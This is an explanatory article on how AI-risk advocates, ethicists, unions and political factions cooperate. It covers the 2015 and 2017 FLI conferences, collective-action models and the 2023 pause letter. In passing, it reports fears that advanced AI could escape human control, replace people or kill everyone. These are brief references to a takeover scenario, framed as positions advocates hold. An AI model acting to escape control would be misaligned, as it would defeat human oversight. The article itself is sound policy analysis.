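# Cooperation among people concerned about AI risk: broad coalitions and focused action

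## Who is worried about AI risk, and what does it mean for them to cooperate?

People who worry about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) work in universities, technology companies, campaign groups, unions and churches, and in the United States they include socialists and former aides of Donald Trump. They disagree about what the danger is. Some think future AI systems could escape human control and kill everyone. Others focus on harm from systems that companies and governments already use, such as biased hiring software or facial recognition. Since 2015, members of these groups have met, signed letters and lobbied together. They have also criticised one another in public, sometimes bitterly, and they still argue about whether to build a broad coalition or to work in small groups with one demand each.

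A coalition is a set of separate groups that act together for a stated purpose while keeping their own aims and organisations. The usual alternative is focused action, in which a small or like-minded group works on one risk or one demand.

### Researchers and company employees

AI safety is the research and advocacy community concerned mainly with accidents, loss of control and catastrophe from advanced AI. Many of its members talk about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), its best-known figures include Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer who used to work at Google, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*.

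Much of the community's money comes from effective altruism, a movement that began with global poverty and gradually turned towards threats to humanity's long-term future. Justen recounts in *A guide to the AI tribes* that in 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the movement's richest funder, published a sharply critical post about the Singularity Institute, the AI-risk organisation of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. But by 2019 leading effective altruists ranked rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the coming century. Karnofsky's organisation, then called Open Philanthropy and now Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

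AI ethics is the research and advocacy community concerned mainly with harms of deployed systems, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse. Timnit Gebru, a prominent member, co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models. Some ethicists argue that talk of a hypothetical superintelligence (an AI system more intelligent than humans in every domain) draws attention away from present harms and the companies responsible for them. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe ethics and safety as overlapping communities, and write that the tension between them became more widely known in March 2023, when ethics researchers attacked an open letter that asked AI companies to pause the training of their largest systems. The two communities do share some concerns. Ethicists worry about autonomous weapons, for example,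 and safety campaigners have spent years lobbying for a treaty on them.

Employees of frontier AI companies (companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta) belong to either community or to neither, but their leverage sets them apart. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, describes how some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 against Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project in which Google took part. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield attributes such successes to a coherent shared culture and to the bargaining power that came from a shortage of AI specialists. Employees can also leave. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to superintelligence.

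### Puerto Rico, Asilomar and the inside game

The first large attempt to bring together people worried about AI risk and people building AI was a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organiser was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others had started in 2014. The programme, recorded in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), covered labour markets, legal liability and the prospects for human-level AI. One session asked whether an "intelligence explosion", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, was science or fiction. The three founders of the AI company DeepMind sat on the organising committee. Yudkowsky spoke on one panel and Google's general counsel on another. The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could repeat a speaker's words without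 permission.

In an open letter that accompanied the conference, signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and attached a list of research topics. Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University. The count eventually reached 11,251. The prominent signatories listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as well as Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia. By September 2026, according to Texas Public Radio, Huang was one of the industry's leading voices against a slowdown. That doesn't necessarily mean he had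 changed his mind, because signing the 2015 letter did not imply support for slowing down.

Soon after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 newsletter* (2015) announced that the entrepreneur Elon Musk had given the institute $10 million for a research programme. The first round of grants paid about $7 million to 37 projects.

Two years later the institute held a follow-up at Asilomar, in California. This time the organisers wanted the participants to agree on principles. The Future of Life Institute reports that the organisers surveyed all the attendees on each version of each candidate principle and kept 23, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. One is that developers should design highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour align with human values. CSER (2017) called the principles a major outcome of the meeting, and several thousand AI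 researchers later signed them.

Writing in 2020, Belfield treated all this as the work of a single "AI community". His list of organisations the community set up between 2014 and 2017 includes a workshop on fairness in machine learning, the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute alongside OpenAI and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI. Readers today will probably see two communities in the list, one for ethics and one for safety, building separate institutions at the same time. Belfield left open whether the AI community would stay cohesive.

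For most of this period, safety advocates preferred to work from within, by taking research jobs at the companies, advising governments, or lobbying from think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this the "inside game". This approach produced results. In October 2023 the Biden administration issued an executive order on AI with transparency rules. Britain set up a government institute that recruited staff from leading laboratories to test their models, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 included testing and disclosure requirements that safety advocates had championed. But the Trump administration rescinded the order, and by the time Transformer's article appeared, the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its Act. Critics of the inside game also feared "safetywashing", in which a company points to its safety staff while it builds more powerful models as fast as before.

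### Campaign groups and newer critics

Several campaign groups come up repeatedly in the history of joint action. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, has moved from hosting researchers to organising mass petitions. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, does technical research and in 2023 gathered signatures from company heads and academics for a one-sentence warning about extinction. ControlAI, which started in London, lobbies legislators to prevent the development of superintelligence.

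PauseAI relies on protest. The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later, its members protested in thirteen countries ahead of an AI summit in Seoul. They want a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems and an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A few activists have gone further. Michael Trazzi, who went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, told the publication Transformer that a one-day protest doesn't put pressure on a company.

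The newest critics of AI came to it from other causes. On the American right, Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* distinguishes practical objections from spiritual ones. On the practical side, Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a congresswoman from Georgia, warned of mass unemployment, and others worry about chatbots that form manipulative or erotic relationships with children. The spiritual objection, which Senator Josh Hawley has pressed hardest, is to "transhumanism", the idea that people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds. According to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, these critics' proposals are sometimes vague, especially about jobs, but tend towards safeguards such as limits on minors' access to chatbots and on data-centre construction. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders, teachers' unions and opponents of corporate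 power have also taken up the issue.

### One map of the factions

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts people concerned about AI risk, and their main opponents, into six factions. Kate Gage directs the American Higher Ground Institute and updated her guide just after the US midterm elections of November 2026. The guide is one organisation's classification and covers American politics.

| Faction | Who belongs to it | What they stand for |
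|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | Venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | AI brings abundance, regulation helps incumbents and China, and one federal law should override state laws |
| AI Safety | The Public First political network, with money from Anthropic and some of its staff | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so the leading companies need binding rules now, with both parties behind them |
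| AI Ethics | Advocates with influence but no election spending | Protection from bias and discrimination |
| AI Populists | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | The problem is who controls AI, and candidates should find the industry's money toxic |
| MAGA Populists | Voters who turned against data centres, and Republican candidates whom both safety and industry groups courted | Child safety and distrust of large technology companies |
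| Pragmatists | People who shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns | Influence through legislative drafting |

Other observers divide the field differently. Texas Public Radio separates "safetyists", who do the research and public advocacy, from effective altruists, who mostly fund it. It also has a category for people who regard AI as a normal technology and reject both the utopian and the dystopian stories. In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, Schneier identifies three camps and suggests telling them apart by their vocabulary. One talks about safety, another about ethics, and the third about security or economics.

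Gage's finer sorting is useful mainly because it separates AI Safety from AI Populists. A public tracker of election spending labels both "pro-safety", but AI Safety takes Anthropic's money, while AI Populists campaign to make such money a liability. The factions also use the word "safety" differently. According to Gage's earlier edition of *The AI Factions*, AI Safety uses it to mean extinction risk, the ethicists bias, and the MAGA Populists child protection, while the Tech Right sees it as a disguised attempt by companies to write their own rules.

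The factions are looser than a table makes them look, and some groups, such as organised labour, do not fit into one. Two unions of teachers and academics help to fund Guardrails Alliance, a political committee that opposes industry-backed candidates, while construction unions want the jobs that data centres bring. Actors and screenwriters are fighting separately over consent and payment for the use of their work as training data, and Gage notes that the main American union federation has not brought these groups to a common position. Child-safety campaigners agree that companies should be held accountable for harm to children but disagree about the remedy. Fairplay and Encode want companies to check users' ages, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, regards that as an identity checkpoint for the whole internet.

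### Five forms of cooperation

"Working together" can mean very different things for groups like these. At least five forms are worth keeping apart:

- Sharing information. At Puerto Rico in 2015, company researchers and people who feared their work talked for three days with no press in the room.
- Dividing work. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, lead the Public First network, which backs Democrats through one committee and Republicans through another.
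- Signing a joint statement, a short public text, such as an open letter, that many people or organisations sign. In March 2026 a teachers' union, a body of Christian leaders and the conservative commentator Glenn Beck all endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute organised.
- Backing one bill or amendment. In July 2025 politicians from Sanders to Hawley supported an amendment that removed a ban on state AI laws from a federal budget bill, and the Senate passed it by 99 votes to 1.
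- Running a standing coalition. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has pressed since 2013 for an international ban on weapons that select and kill targets on their own.

Some forms of cooperation require much more agreement than others. People can exchange information while they disagree about every policy. An alliance behind one amendment needs a common position on that amendment and can dissolve after the vote. This is convenient for the members, but it also leaves them less prepared for the next fight. Opponents of state AI laws soon tried again through a defence bill, and in December 2025 an executive order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws, so the groups that had allied in July had to regroup.

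A standing coalition avoids that problem, but it needs permanent staff, money and a way to settle disputes. It can also keep going through a long series of steps. Within a year of the Killer Robots campaign's launch, governments had agreed to take up autonomous weapons in an existing UN arms-control forum. AI and robotics researchers added an open letter in 2015, which 4,500 of them signed. In 2018, fifty researchers boycotted a South Korean university over its suspected weapons work, until the university made clear it would not do any. Belfield credits this effort with putting the weapons firmly on the international agenda, though it had not produced a ban when he wrote.

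### Breadth of membership and breadth of demands

A coalition can be broad in its membership, meaning that its members differ widely from one another, or in its demands, meaning that it campaigns on many separate issues. People who argue over "broad" coalitions often confuse the two.

The alliance of July 2025 had a broad membership but a narrow agenda, with progressive senators and Trump's populist allies united on a single amendment. The group that endorsed the 23 Asilomar principles had a broader agenda but a narrower membership of AI researchers, entrepreneurs and scholars, many of whom already knew one another from Puerto Rico. They were individuals at a conference, so "coalition" fits them only loosely. A single organisation can also choose to combine a broad membership with a narrow agenda. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that the group welcomes anyone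 with any worry about AI, on condition that they accept its proposed solutions.

That condition is harder to maintain when the members are powerful themselves. In September 2026 Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Texas Public Radio reported that both called for significant restrictions on AI development. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted to slow development, create a national regulator and cut China off from American AI technology. They could campaign together for a slowdown, but a programme that included all their demands would commit the coalition to seeking a treaty with China while denying it American AI technology.

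## Why is joint action hard even for people who agree?

Even groups that want the same law for the same reasons often fail to work for it together. Social scientists have tried to explain such failures since the 1960s. They were thinking mostly of farmers, strikers and rioters, but much of their reasoning also applies to people who worry about AI.

### Free riding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines a free rider as someone who enjoys a benefit but contributes nothing to producing it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that free riding can stop a large group from acting even when every member agrees on the goal and how to reach it.

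His argument depends on what he calls a collective good, which nobody can feasibly keep from the rest of a group if anyone in the group has it. Laws are usually collective goods. When the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws in July 2025, every group that opposed the ban got what it wanted, including any that had not lobbied against it.

Olson compares lobbying to selling in a competitive market. All the producers of a crop want a high price, but no single producer can raise it by holding back his own harvest, so each sells as much as he can and the price falls. A lobby for price supports has the same problem. One producer's dues make no noticeable difference to whether the lobby wins, and if it wins he gets the higher price anyway, so a rational and self-interested producer pays nothing. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom writes that people soon called this the "zero contribution thesis".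 Olson also cites the national state as evidence. It can appeal to patriotism and it provides services that nobody can do without, yet no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions.

Small groups do better because one member may gain enough to pay for everything. Suppose a campaign for an AI law costs $6 million, and three organizations value the law at $10 million, $1 million and $1 million. The first will pay for the whole campaign if it has to, and the other two will get the law for nothing. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. If twelve organizations each value the law at $1 million, its total value is the same, but none of them will pay for the campaign alone. AI safety, which grew around a few rich funders, has been closer to the first case. A coalition of unions, churches and parents' groups would be closer to the second.

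Olson found his theory of little use for philanthropic lobbies, whose supporters campaign on behalf of other people. He also noted that members of a utopian movement expect an enormous or even infinite benefit, so even a minute increase in its probability could justify a real personal sacrifice. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone is in a similar position, whereas for a teachers' union AI is one issue among many. This suggests that free riding would be worst among the less committed members that a broad coalition adds.

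But those members may already have a source of money that AI campaigners lack. Olson argued that the strongest American lobbies sustained themselves by offering benefits that only members could get, such as insurance. Cooperatives associated with the Farmers Union, for example, normally deducted the union's dues from the payments they owed to farmers. The National Farmers Organization tried to recruit members without such businesses and had great trouble. A union that collects dues for bargaining over pay can spend some of that money on AI campaigning without asking each member to donate to it.

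Groups that work only on AI risk have to persuade donors. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small lobby group in Washington, held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years and drafted a bill to license advanced AI. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, then warned that it would have to close unless it found new money within 30 days, and it did close. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a post by a former employee, puts advocacy's share of AI safety funding at less than 3%.

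The former employee attributes CAIP's problems to causes other than free riding, even though any law it won would have benefited donors who gave it nothing. CAIP hired too quickly, its staff disagreed about direction, and many funders had research backgrounds and preferred projects with immediate, concrete results. That preference is probably bad for coalitions too. Hosting calls and commenting on other groups' drafts benefits all the members, but the organisation that does this work has little to show a funder.

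### Waiting for others to go first

Some contributions burden people so little that they hardly notice. Olson counted voting and signing petitions among these, and for most citizens, signing an open letter about AI is similar. But an employee who signs a letter against her own company may lose her job, and she is safer if 500 colleagues sign as well.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, analysed decisions in which the benefits and drawbacks of acting depend on how many others act. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before she will. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than teachers with tenure, because they face more danger if only a few people strike.

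His main example is a crowd that may or may not riot, but the same reasoning applies to a letter circulated among 100 employees of an AI company. Suppose one employee will sign even if nobody else does, so her threshold is 0. Another will sign once he sees one signature, another once she sees two, and so on up to a person who needs to see 99. The first employee signs, which leads the second to sign, then the third, and so on until all 100 have signed.

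If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first employee still signs, but nobody is willing to be second, and the letter ends with one signature. A newspaper would report a staff revolt in the first case and a lone malcontent in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter therefore warned against inferring what individuals want from what a group does, and by the same reasoning a small protest against AI is weak evidence that the public doesn't care.

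The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of people who have acted by time t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the process stops when F(r) = r. Counting people instead of shares, the original group has F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2, F(2) = 3 and so on up to 100. In the altered group F(0) = 1 but F(1) is also 1, so the process stops there. F(2) is still 3, however. If an organiser could persuade just one more person to sign early, the other 98 would follow.

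Real groups are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that adding a small amount of randomness to individual behaviour in the model makes the outcome less sensitive to such changes. In the example, one impulsive signature would fill the gap.

Joint action is harder when people can't see one another, as Granovetter's rioters can but people considering a letter often can't. Suppose two laboratory directors would each sign a warning if the other did, and each has heard privately that the other is willing. If neither knows that the other has heard this, each may expect the other not to sign, and so not sign either. They lack common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. A published list of names can create it, because each signatory sees the list and knows that the others see it.

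Organisers can also spare people the risk of going first by collecting signatures privately and publishing them all at once. In the altered group, where the public process stopped at one, nobody has a threshold above 99, so by Granovetter's definition all 100 employees would agree to appear on a list with 99 others. The gap at threshold 1 doesn't matter if the organiser promises to publish no names until she has them all.

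This depends on trust in the organiser, who could leak a name or publish too early. It also assumes that people care only about how many others sign. But a union leader may want another union on the list, and a Republican may withdraw on seeing a particular Democrat. Even after the letter is published, signatories who want a law still have to pay for a campaign, and they face Olson's problem again.

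### The unilateralist's curse

Free riding and waiting lead to too little action, but there can also be too much. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) points out that when any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects them all, the step will be taken too often. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, released some because he thought a few rabbits could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

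The idea comes from auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the person who takes a disputed step is usually the one with the highest opinion of it, and the highest opinion in a large group is likely to be too high.

Suppose N groups are each considering a step that would in fact do harm, and each has an independent probability p of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The probability P that at least one group goes ahead is

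P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly going ahead with a harmful step, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This can happen even if no group is selfish or reckless. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each group estimates the step's value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the chance of a mistake depends on how harmful the step is. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, each group has about a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With four such groups, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%.

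In AI-risk advocacy, one group might harm the whole effort by backing a bill that turns safety into a partisan cause, or by staging a stunt that discredits everyone else. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that the protest group Stop AI named a person as having made threats towards AI companies. PauseAI had organised a protest with the same person the year before, and PauseAI US had to state publicly that it did not work with Stop AI and was committed to nonviolence.

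Funders have a similar fear. According to *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, they set a high bar for advocacy partly because it can polarise an issue or lock in bad rules, whereas failed research usually just wastes effort. The former employee accepts this danger but thinks the bar is too high, because AI is becoming a political issue whether or not safety advocates take part, so their involvement should be compared with what politics would be like without them. That seems right, and the formula can't settle the disagreement because it is based on the assumption that the step is harmful.

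Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the groups share their evidence and reasoning, which may remove the disagreement. They also suggest that a group that can't talk to the others ask what the step would be worth if its own estimate were the most optimistic, and then require a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, a lone group should act whenever its estimate is above zero, while each of four groups should wait for an estimate above 1.

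The groups can also let a collective procedure decide. They might hold a majority vote, follow existing laws or customs, or imagine how a vote would go if they can't hold one. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, and they kept to the moratorium until a conference at Asilomar settled on guidelines in February 1975. Voting helps a great deal if the groups' errors are independent. In the example with ten groups, the chance that six or more wrongly favour the harmful step is about 0.015%, compared with a 65% chance that at least one group takes it when each decides alone.

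Independence is a strong assumption for AI safety groups, however. Anton Leicht writes in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that the same funders and a closely connected leadership decided which organisations to create, and that the resulting organisations are rather alike. If all ten groups think exactly alike, the chance that at least one makes the mistake falls from 65% to 10%, but all ten then make it together, so a vote would not help.

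In the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, one mistaken refusal can block a plan that needs everyone's consent, just as one permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. The same can happen in a coalition that publishes only what every member approves. If each of ten members independently has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good statement, the coalition will lose the statement about 65% of the time. If it instead required 90% approval, as the 2017 Asilomar conference did for its principles, one member could object without blocking the statement, and the chance of losing it would fall to about 26%.

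Deferring to the group can be a mistake, because the minority is sometimes right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had deferred to an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history does not clearly favour conformity.

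"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives three replies to the objection that people who acted alone, such as Daniel Ellsberg, have sometimes been right. People may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who did damage. Past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it. And someone who imagines a vote before acting alone could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted Ellsberg to leak the Pentagon Papers.

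Deciding by vote creates another difficulty, because the dissenter can choose who counts as a voter. An employee who wants to expose a danger at an AI company might lose a vote among her colleagues but win one among the public. Bostrom and colleagues see arguments for both widening and narrowing the group of voters, and don't settle the question. They also offer the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", which suits a biologist who can disagree with a moratorium and still observe it. The slogan is less useful to a campaign group, because such a group acts mainly by saying what it thinks.

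### Different funders, principles and theories of change

The obstacles so far would arise even among groups with identical aims, but groups worried about AI risk usually have aims that differ, at least in detail. In an online discussion of neglected AI policies, a member of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, complained that the movement was "highly uncoordinated" and that everyone was "pushing their own idea". The same person then recommended CeSIA's proposal, red lines for unacceptable risks, as a good candidate for a coalition to adopt. It may be one, but other groups presumably think the same of their own proposals.

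Another participant, who had worked on coordination among American AI safety advocates, replied that the work had helped somewhat but had limits. The organisations had different funders, principles and interests. Telling each one what the others were doing would not make them choose a single task and drop their own projects to support it.

The result can be many proposals, most of which nobody is pursuing. The post under discussion listed eleven "orphaned" policies, including insurance requirements for AI developers and a crisis hotline between governments. In its author's view, nobody had worked these out in enough detail or taken them to the people who could enact them. Legislators also have little time to compare alternatives. Green-Lowe estimated that an average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If ten groups each bring a different bill, each bill gets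 two or three minutes.

Some funders worry that advocacy groups compete for this time. The former CAIP employee, in *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, thinks they mostly don't, because a good meeting makes people more interested in the next one. Senator Richard Blumenthal, for example, spoke at a CAIP event and later went to other AI safety events. This is a reasonable defence of having many groups, but it is stronger if they ask for compatible things.

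Leicht's account of shared funders and the complaint about different funders seem to contradict each other, but both may be partly right. Organisations with similar staff and methods may apply to the same few funders, which gives each a reason to show that its policy is distinctive. If so, bringing in new funders could make the groups more varied without making them easier to coordinate.

People who fear the same catastrophe can differ on principle about whether to accept a compromise, and shared information about the risk will not settle that disagreement. In *The Flood*, Leicht discusses a draft that would have strengthened and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, in exchange for overriding many state laws on AI development. He thought the gains for safety were real, though he could see reasons to hold out for better terms. Prominent AI safety groups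 rejected the draft outright because it overrode state laws.

They also have different theories of change, or ideas about how their work will achieve the result they want. Some try to persuade officials directly, relying on expertise and on the officials' trust. A Social Change Lab report quoted in Transformer called most AI advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". PauseAI also wants more expert proposals, but argues that governments are more likely to act on them if a civic movement presses them to, and that funders have badly neglected the work of building one.

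Although the two approaches could in principle support each other, they compete for the same donations, and the same event can help one and hurt the other. A noisy protest outside a company may bring PauseAI new members but make it harder for a policy adviser to persuade the company's managers to accept outside testing. If the protesters call it off, they give up their main source of pressure, and the adviser can hardly endorse it without losing the access her work depends on.

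## What did the 2023 pause letter ask for, who signed it and what came of it?

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company stopped. The letter is still useful for studying how people worried about AI act together, partly because its critics held a wide range of views and partly because two students asked signatories why they had signed.

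### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asks all AI laboratories to pause immediately, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It calls for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the companies can't arrange this quickly, the letter asks governments to impose a moratorium.

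During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write a shared set of safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. Other AI research and the sale of existing products could continue. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the request concerned only the very few developers able to train the systems covered by the pause.

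The institute also asked developers, with no time limit, to help policymakers establish new AI regulators, tracking of highly capable models and large stocks of computing power, watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic material, auditing and certification, legal liability for harm, public funding for technical safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. It wanted this work to go on alongside the pause, and a government could have adopted any of the seven policies without stopping a training run. In April the institute added a longer paper of policy recommendations.

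The institute gave many of its reasons as four questions. Two are about propaganda and the automation of jobs, which trouble AI ethicists and unions. The other two are about nonhuman minds that might replace people and losing control of civilisation, which are the main fears in AI safety. A reader could therefore support the letter for any of several reasons.

### Collecting and counting the signatures

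The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. Everyone else first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign, so most signatories had no say in the wording. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in the industry in the weeks before publication. The text was under embargo during this time, which should have spared signatories the risk of being the first to sign publicly.

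Someone shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and people maliciously added false names. Yann LeCun, who had signed the institute's 2015 letter but not this one, was briefly listed. The letter depended heavily on who had signed it, but the institute admitted that it had had trouble verifying signatures. It later vouched for the names at the top of the list. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023), the institute paused processing signatures to deal with worries about fakes, and a backlog built up.

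The genuine early signatories were a varied group. Fortune (2023) named Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the American politician Andrew Yang also signed. Engineers who worked for DeepMind signed too, according to Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs*. But the list did not include the people who could grant the letter's main request, the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies were the most likely to train a system more powerful than GPT-4. They did sign a much shorter warning two months later.

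Sources disagree widely about how many signatures the letter received. Fortune reported more than 1,100 on 29 March, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 two days later. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the letter had gathered over 50,000 in less than two months. But Aguirre (2024), who was the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the total was more than 30,000 a year after the letter was published. The institute's page showed 31,810 in 2026.

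The larger figure probably includes every name submitted, and the smaller one only those that the Future of Life Institute published after checking them. On one of its open-letter pages, the institute describes an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a vetting team. If this explanation is right, more than a third of the submissions were never published. But it is only an inference from the institute's procedures, and the published figure is safer to use.

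### What the early signatories thought

Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked people who signed the letter whether they expected a six-month pause and whether they feared for humanity's survival. The study was done for a university course and was not peer reviewed.

They wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses were public and to nearly all the early signatories with a connection to MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest in writing. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, law professors and company heads. In the questionnaires, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that a moratorium was necessary, that one would happen, that the letter reflected their own thoughts, and that the signatories were largely united in their view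 of AI.

Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted anybody who signed had expected a pause. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

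They signed to get attention, and Struckman and Kupiec distinguish three intended audiences, one of which was the developers of large models. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers didn't believe the companies wanted to destroy the world, but he thought they were unlikely to pause because they didn't trust one another to do the same. Perilli was more pessimistic and expected that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build human-level AI would ignore a group of worried researchers.

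Other signatories wanted to influence regulators. The roboticist Alan Winfield said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School, had less faith in governments, which he thought generally understood technology only as a source of tax revenue.

Nearly all the respondents also hoped to reach the public, including two with very different worries. James Koppel, who was most worried about existential risk, would have done a lot to get one more person to take AI risk seriously. Joe Kwon, who worked on making current models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy with the public attention even if the moratorium failed.

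Respondents worried about false information, emotional attachment to chatbots, fraud, weapons, unemployment, badly paid data workers and the power of a few companies. Very few mentioned the environment. They agreed that companies were releasing poorly understood systems too quickly and that AI needed some regulation, but they disagreed about how much. Perilli did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing, while Koppel thought that nobody should develop anything more powerful than GPT-4. Vardi and two others mentioned controls as tight as those on nuclear and biological weapons. These differences would have made it hard to write a bill that they all supported.

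Struckman and Kupiec call their sample exceptionally small and its bias "unabashed". Everyone they wrote to had signed early, the design favoured MIT, and about three-quarters of their emails produced no contribution. People with unusual reasons for signing may have been keener to explain themselves. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when no pause was in sight, and some respondents may have remembered themselves as more sceptical than they had been in March. So the study can't show what share of more than 30,000 signatories feared extinction or expected a pause. But it did find several people who, like Vardi, signed without fully agreeing with the letter, which is enough to show that a signature was not proof of agreement. The institute conceded in its FAQs that not all the signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent".

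### The objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it was too weak. In an article for *Time*, he welcomed it as a step in the right direction but argued for an indefinite pause. He feared that researchers might need decades to learn how to control an AI more intelligent than humans, and that one built before then might kill everyone. His colleague Nate Soares also thought the letter didn't go far enough, but he signed it.

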